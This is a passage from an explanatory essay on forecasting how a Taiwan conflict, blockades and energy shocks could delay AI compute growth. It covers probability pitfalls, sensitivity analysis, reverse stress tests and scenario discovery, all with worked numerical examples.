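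The invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

A vivid blockade scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If a quarantine has a 30% chance, grows into a full blockade in 40% of cases, and the blockade lasts a year in 10% of those, the probability of all three events is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.2%. These figures are illustrative, but few readers of such a scenario would guess so low.

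Asking for counts instead of percentages helps people avoid rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question was how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% made this mistake. An analyst can ask experts how many of 100 possible futures include a quarantine, and in how many of those it lasts a year.

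### Why many branches inflate the total

Splitting a possibility into parts tends to raise the total probability people give it. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that Stanford students gave a 58% chance that a random American death was due to natural causes. Other students judged the parts separately and gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which add up to 73%. Tetlock found a similar effect when he took political experts through scenario exercises. Their probabilities added up to more than 100%, and the more open-minded experts inflated theirs most.

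Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance to any serious disruption of compute, but rates five kinds of disruption separately at a total of 70%. With 60% for no disruption, the sum is 130%. Dividing every figure by 1.3 brings the sum back to 100%, but it lowers the chance of no disruption to 46% and raises the total risk from 40% to 54%. It is safer to set the total at 40% first and then divide it among the five kinds.

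This correction works only for outcomes that exclude one another. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts about 30 possible conflicts in 2026. The experts gave 28 of them, including a crisis between China and Taiwan, at least a 50% chance. These answers are consistent because all 28 could happen in the same year. If they are also well calibrated, at least 14 of the conflicts should occur on average. Counting them in January 2027 would show whether the experts were too gloomy.

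Leaving out a branch causes the opposite error. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start. With the full list, people gave "all other problems" a probability of 8%. When the researchers removed branches that had accounted for another 39%, that figure should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also overlooked what was missing.

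### The war missing from AI timelines

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that most forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone treat a war over Taiwan as a war about AI, although China could attack for older reasons before its leaders take advanced AI seriously. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, China considers an invasion or blockade only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario, a blockade comes as late as 2034, after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. The essay accepts that a model can leave out shocks such as a war over Taiwan, but argues that forecasters should say so and estimate how likely the shocks are.

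Short timelines leave less time for a war to happen first. With an illustrative 5% chance of war each year, the chance of one before a milestone two years away is about 10%, compared with 34% for a milestone eight years away. If the American officials are right that the danger is low until 2028, a war before a milestone in 2027 is even less likely than the 5% rate implies.

The essay concedes much of this. Its author first wrote that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected rapid takeoff in the 2030s, then corrected this after one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected. Only some of them had median dates in the 2030s, and even they gave a 50% chance of takeoff before their median date. Fast AI progress in 2026 has made the reply more persuasive for near-term milestones. It is not very persuasive for forecasts that extend into the 2030s, and it doesn't cover a war that AI progress itself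 provokes.

The size of the effect is even less certain than the odds. The essay cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC and another that processor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. It also suggests a war could alert leaders to AI's importance, which might lead to secret crash programmes or to sabotage that holds both sides back.

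### Which number suits which decision

Once each outcome has a probability, the analyst can combine them. As an illustration, suppose there is a 60% chance of no delay, a 30% chance of a three-month delay and a 10% chance of a 24-month delay.

mean delay = 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.3 months

The median delay is zero because more than half of the probability is on no delay, but the 24-month case accounts for 2.4 of the 3.3 months of expected delay. A forecaster who leaves war out of a timeline may therefore get the median right and still miss most of the risk.

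The mean is useful when costs rise steadily with each month of delay. A company that pays $100 million a month for idle data halls can expect to lose an average of $330 million, and could use that figure to judge the price of insurance. The median is better for someone who has to name a single date and wants to keep the typical error small.

Neither is safe for a start-up with enough cash for 12 months. A reserve based on the mean would last 3.3 months, which is enough for the short delay but not for the long one. The start-up needs to know that it has a 10% chance of running out of money. A government writing rules for dangerous models has the opposite problem, because it is harmed if the models arrive before the rules. It should plan for no delay, which has a 60% chance.

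The mean delay depends heavily on the chance of the 24-month delay, which is the number forecasters know least about. Raising that chance from 5% to 15%, and lowering the chance of no delay by the same amount, raises the mean from 2.1 to 4.5 months but leaves the median at zero. An insurer would gain more from a better estimate of the chance of a long blockade than from a more precise estimate of the three-month delay.

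## Stress-test the scenarios

Analysts can find out which estimates are worth improving by varying a scenario's assumptions and seeing how the delay changes. The five main ways to do this range from an hour's work in a spreadsheet to a wargame with dozens of players.

### Change one assumption at a time

The analyst starts with a central case, sets a low and a high value for each input, and then changes one input at a time to see how much the delay depends on it. The table's central case is the chip section's blockade example, which assumes a 90% Taiwanese share, a 26-week halt, a 13-week restart and four weeks of stocks, and gives a delay of 6.2 months. The low and high values are illustrative.

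| Input | Values tried | Delay in months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the halt | 13 to 39 weeks | 3.7 to 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Restart time | 6 to 20 weeks | 4.8 to 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Taiwan's share of new AI chips | 60% to 95% | 3.9 to 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Stocks abroad | 8 weeks to none | 5.4 to 7.1 | 1.7 |
| Share of lost chips that other suppliers replace | 20% to none | 4.8 to 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Yearly growth of the compute stock | 2.5 times to 1.5 times | 5.9 to 6.7 | 0.8 |

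The growth rate hardly affects the delay, so analysts who disagree about the baseline can still agree on the delay. The length of the halt affects it most, partly because the range of possible lengths is so wide. If that range were narrowed to 22 to 30 weeks, the length of the halt would change the delay by only 1.7 months, less than the restart time does.

This method can miss dangerous combinations. Asian chipmakers replaced Qatari helium mainly with American helium in 2026, so removing Qatar's supply alone barely changes the delay. Removing only American helium might not change it much either if Qatar were exporting. Losing both could stop factories, but each supplier would still rank near the bottom of the table.

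Some inputs also need to be changed together. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) points out that more efficient AI uses less energy per task but also spreads faster. If electricity per task halves and people run three times as many tasks, total electricity use rises by 50%. An analyst who changed only the efficiency would predict a 50% fall.

### Draw all the inputs together

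The analyst has to change several inputs at once to see their combined effects. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a study of global data-centre deployment, pairs four paths for data-centre growth with nine climate policies and works through all 36 combinations. Testing every combination becomes impractical with more inputs, since ten inputs with four values each give over a million combinations.

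A joint simulation samples them instead. The analyst decides how likely each value of each input is, draws a full set at random, calculates the delay and repeats this thousands of times. This gives a probability for each range of delays. Rare events need many draws, because an event with a 1% chance will turn up about 10 times in 1,000 draws, and often as few as 7 or as many as 13.

The hard part is deciding how the inputs move together. Suppose a fuel crisis and a halt in chip production each have a 10% chance in a given year. If they are independent, both happen 1% of the time:

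0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

If a fuel crisis raises the chance of a halt to 40%, both happen four times as often:

0.1 × 0.4 = 4%

The halt can still have a 10% chance overall if its chance in years without a fuel crisis is about 6.7%. Someone who checked each probability separately would find nothing wrong with either version.

The difference matters most when two shocks together cause more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose either shock alone causes a one-month delay and both together cause a 12-month delay. The average delay is then 0.3 months if the shocks are independent and 0.6 months if they are linked.

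An easy way to build in such links is to draw the conflict first, then draw the other variables from ranges that fit it. A draw with a blockade of Taiwan would then usually come with scarce fuel, a long halt in chip supply and expensive loans. Links can also develop over time. Ross and Ross add random shocks between periods in their energy scenarios, so a scenario can switch to a different state partway through.

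*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) simulates many plausible ways companies could spread their data centres across regions to estimate a range for electricity demand. If several companies would choose the same region for its cheap power, an analyst who samples each company's location independently will understate how much compute a single blackout could stop.

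Joint simulations fail when they turn invented probabilities into precise-looking answers. Nobody has data on how a blockade of Taiwan affects chip production, so the 40% above is a judgement. If it were 20%, the two shocks would coincide 2% of the time instead of 4%. The analyst should run the simulation with several values and publish all the results.

### Start from a bad outcome

A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable delay and works back to what could cause it. If the compute stock doubles every year, a delay of d months at the end of the year requires developers to lose this share of the year's additions:

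share lost = 2 × (1 − 2^(−d/12))

A one-month delay requires the loss of 11% of the year's chip additions, a three-month delay 32%, a six-month delay 59% and a 12-month delay all of them. A longer delay would also require the destruction of installed chips, or a break in supply that lasts into the next year.

The next step is to find events that could remove 59%. If restarting production takes 13 weeks and stocks last four, a complete halt in Taiwan would have to last about 25 weeks. South Korean companies make about 82% of high-bandwidth memory, so a halt of about 28 weeks in South Korea would have the same effect. An analyst who began with a Taiwan scenario might never have considered a crisis in Korea.

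The calculation also rules out some causes. Rationing that closes half of Taiwan's chip factories can't cause a six-month delay within a year, because even a full year of it removes only 45% of new chips. Cancelled data centres in regions with expensive power can't either, since they removed only 1.5–3% of new capacity in the energy section's example.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, used this method for geopolitical risk in 2026. Its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes how each of 110 banks had to invent a scenario that would cut its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points, somewhat more than the 2.25–2.5 points that European banking sectors typically lost in a bad year over the past two decades. The banks could assume that interest rates would change, but not that governments would offer new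 help.

The banks' scenarios varied widely. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, and others chose the war in Ukraine, trade disputes between China and the United States or tensions in the Taiwan Strait. The ECB (2026) announced the results on 31 July and concluded that banks could design scenarios suited to their own risks but that some of their methods were weak.

Some banks weakened their stress tests by letting a severe shock affect only part of their business. Several projected a large loss of capital but little strain on their cash reserves, although past crises have usually brought both. An AI scenario would have the same flaw if it assumed that Taiwan was closed for a year but developers' borrowing costs stayed the same.

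The ECB also looked at how large a shock each bank needed to reach the target. If a bank needed an implausibly large shock, it might be very safe, or its model might not be sensitive enough to adverse conditions. The same doubt applies to a compute model in which only a world war can delay AI by three months.

Many banks also planned to rescue themselves in the same way, with 59% planning to suspend or cut dividends and 40% planning to sell loans or other assets. But selling is much harder when other banks are selling too. AI developers could have a similar problem with rented chips. If five developers each plan to rent 15 units of compute in a crisis but only 30 are available, an even split would give them six each, less than half of what they planned for.

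A reverse stress test doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is, and it finds only the causes that someone thinks to check. The ECB partly solved the second problem by having 110 banks search separately.

### Find the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making tests a plan instead of a scenario. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions. The analyst runs the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, marks the ones where it fails, and looks for a short description of what they have in common. The planners then change the plan and run it again.

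Searching for that description is called scenario discovery. Groves and Lempert (2007) used an early version for water planning in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. Benjamin Bryant, in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, explains that the aim is to let decision-makers hedge against the conditions that would ruin their policy.

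A good description scores well on two measures:

coverage = failures that fit the description ÷ all failures

density = failures that fit the description ÷ all futures that fit it

Low coverage means that the description misses many failures. Low density means that it includes many futures in which the plan works.

Coverage and density usually conflict. The EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows this with data from a 2010 study by Bryant and Lempert, in which an energy policy fails in 89 of 882 futures. An algorithm first finds a description that fits 45 futures, all of them failures. Its density is 100%, but it covers only 51% of failures and needs six conditions. A looser description with four conditions fits 87 futures, 67 of them failures, which raises coverage to 75% but lowers density to 77%. Dropping a condition that isn't statistically significant makes little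 difference and leaves 21 failures, for which the algorithm finds no usable second description.

A developer could use the method to decide how many chips to hold in reserve. Suppose it considers a 13-week reserve and counts the plan as a failure if it still loses at least a third of a year's new chips, which would leave it about three months behind. The futures combine five lengths of halt (4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 weeks), three restart times (6, 13 and 20 weeks), three values for Taiwan's share (60%, 75% and 90%) and two for the share that other suppliers replace (none and 20%). The plan fails in 22 of the 90 resulting futures, according to the formula from the chip section. All these numbers are illustrative.

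| Description of the failures | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt of at least 24 weeks | 36 | 21 | 95% | 58% |
| The same, with a restart of at least 13 weeks | 24 | 18 | 82% | 75% |
| The same, with Taiwan making at least 75% of chips | 16 | 14 | 64% | 88% |

The second row is probably the most useful. It shows that the reserve is likely to be too small if a halt lasts about half a year and the factories then restart slowly. The plan fails in 42 futures with a four-week reserve but in only three with a 26-week reserve.

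This count seems to overstate the case for the largest reserve because it leaves out the delay caused by storing chips instead of using them. A developer that doubles its compute every year and stores 13 weeks of planned deliveries ends the year with 175 units in use instead of 200. That puts it 2.3 months behind even if there is no war. Storing 26 weeks of deliveries puts it five months behind, which is longer than the delay the reserve was meant to prevent.

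A better plan might be to use the extra chips for something the developer could stop, such as free accounts, and move them to research if supplies fail. This would protect research but not total compute. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments short of money should favour measures that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones. Unlike stored chips, which are useful only in a shortage, chips already in use meet both criteria.

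The most common mistake with this method is to read the share of failures as a probability. The plan fails in 24% of the futures because of the values chosen for the grid, and adding more short halts would lower that share.

The descriptions can also have the wrong shape. Most algorithms draw boxes, with a separate limit for each input. In the reserve example, a slightly shorter halt can do the same damage if the restart takes longer, so the true boundary slopes. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (2026), ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel tested an algorithm that can draw sloping boundaries and found it did no better overall than the established ones. Sloping rules are also harder to explain. The paper cites advice from Peter Schwartz, the former Shell planner, to use at most three or four descriptions, each with two or three uncertainties.

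### Bring in critics

All these calculations leave out whatever the analyst didn't think of. Critics can help by listing a plan's assumptions and asking what would make each one fail.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, did this for American AI policy. It identified five assumptions:

- Chip controls will hold back Chinese chip production.
- The United States can confine Chinese AI competition to China.
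- American developers can stop rivals from copying the results of their investment.
- Other countries will come to depend on American chips, software and cloud services.
- AI will need a huge increase in electricity supply.

For each one, Rhodium listed the forces that support it, the forces that could stop it and the events to watch.

Some of Rhodium's doubts look well founded almost two years later. It questioned whether developers could keep rivals from free-riding, and the White House has since accused Moonshot of distilling an American model on a large scale. It also warned that supply chains, sites and permits could obstruct large American data centres, as they did in 2026. But a review can miss the same risks as the plan it examines. The five assumptions don't include continued chip shipments from Taiwan, although American policy depends on them.

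An analyst can use Rhodium's headings for the scenarios described earlier:

| Assumption | What supports it | What could break it | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's chip factories keep priority for electricity | Their importance to Taiwan's economy | Hospitals and homes without power | Official rationing plans |
| American gas stays cheap | Production grew faster than exports in 2026 | A very cold winter, or more export terminals | Henry Hub prices and export approvals |
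| Developers keep the same share of chips for research | OpenAI used about half for research in 2025 | A shortage that cuts revenue from users | Usage limits and price rises |

Critics should not work for the people whose plan they are testing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that influential forecasting models usually come from one team or person, and that outsiders haven't systematically tried to reproduce them. They call for independent groups that challenge a model's main assumptions, publish how much its results depend on them, and compare its predictions with what happens. Language models drafted most of the paper's text, which the researchers then checked and revised.

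AI could also simulate some of the critics. Ross and Ross point out that users can change the number and expertise of the simulated experts on their panel just by changing the prompt. This makes criticism easy to get, but experts simulated by one model may all overlook the same things, so they are a poor replacement for people with different experience.

Wargames go further by letting critics play the opponent, as CSIS did in its five free-play games on Taiwan. They are expensive, so analysts can run only a few, and players who know they are in a game may take risks that a government would avoid.

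### Signals that should trigger a revision

A scenario can become outdated within weeks, so its author should say in advance what would make it worth revising. Sarma and colleagues want such triggers to be concrete and observable, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. At that point, the rule for converting lost compute into delay would need rechecking.

The thresholds in the next table are illustrative.

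| Signal | Threshold | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's LNG stocks | Below nine days of normal use for two weeks, compared with the usual 12 | Add a case with rationing, and restart the fuel calculation from current gas and coal stocks |
| War-risk insurance for ships bound for Taiwan | Premiums triple and stay there for two weeks | Assume fewer ship arrivals, and work out the quarantine scenario in detail |
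| Delivery times for AI chips | Eight weeks longer than in the previous quarter, while shipments fall | Raise the share of chips lost |
| Export rules | A published ban on a product that at least 5% of new AI chips need | Remove the supply from the date the ban takes effect, and say whose models it delays |

Each signal can mislead. Gas stocks can fall because a tanker is late, and chip production in the CSIS model depends more on coal than on gas. Insurers may raise premiums during a military drill that ends a few days later. Delivery times doubled in the 2020–22 chip shortage mainly because demand surged, which is why the threshold also requires shipments to fall. Export rules are the clearest signal, but buyers may have stockpiled before the official notice.

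False alarms are common when the event is rare. Suppose a crisis has a 2% chance of starting in any quarter, and a signal appears before 80% of crises but also in 10% of quiet quarters. Then

chance of a crisis after the signal = (0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 14%

That is seven times the usual risk, which is a good reason to update the scenario but probably not to spend a billion dollars on chips. If a second signal is equally reliable and its false alarms are independent of the first's, the chance when both appear rises to 57%. But insurers, shipowners and fuel buyers read the same news, so a second signal often raises the chance by less than that.

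Some crises, like the Gulf war, come without useful warning, so work that takes months, such as arranging a second memory supplier, has to start before the signals appear.

### Judging someone else's scenario

Readers can judge a scenario without rebuilding its model by asking a few questions:

- Does the baseline already include part of the Gulf war's effect?
- Could an outsider tell whether each step had happened?
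- Does each input become more expensive, or impossible to buy?
- Was the build-out short of chips or of power before the shock?
- How does supply recover after the first year?
- Whose models are late, and is the delay in training, release or wide use?
- Do the shocks have a common cause that makes them more likely to coincide?
- Would the proposed response still work if everyone tried it at once?
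- Which assumption would reverse the conclusion? An author who can't name one probably hasn't tested the scenario.
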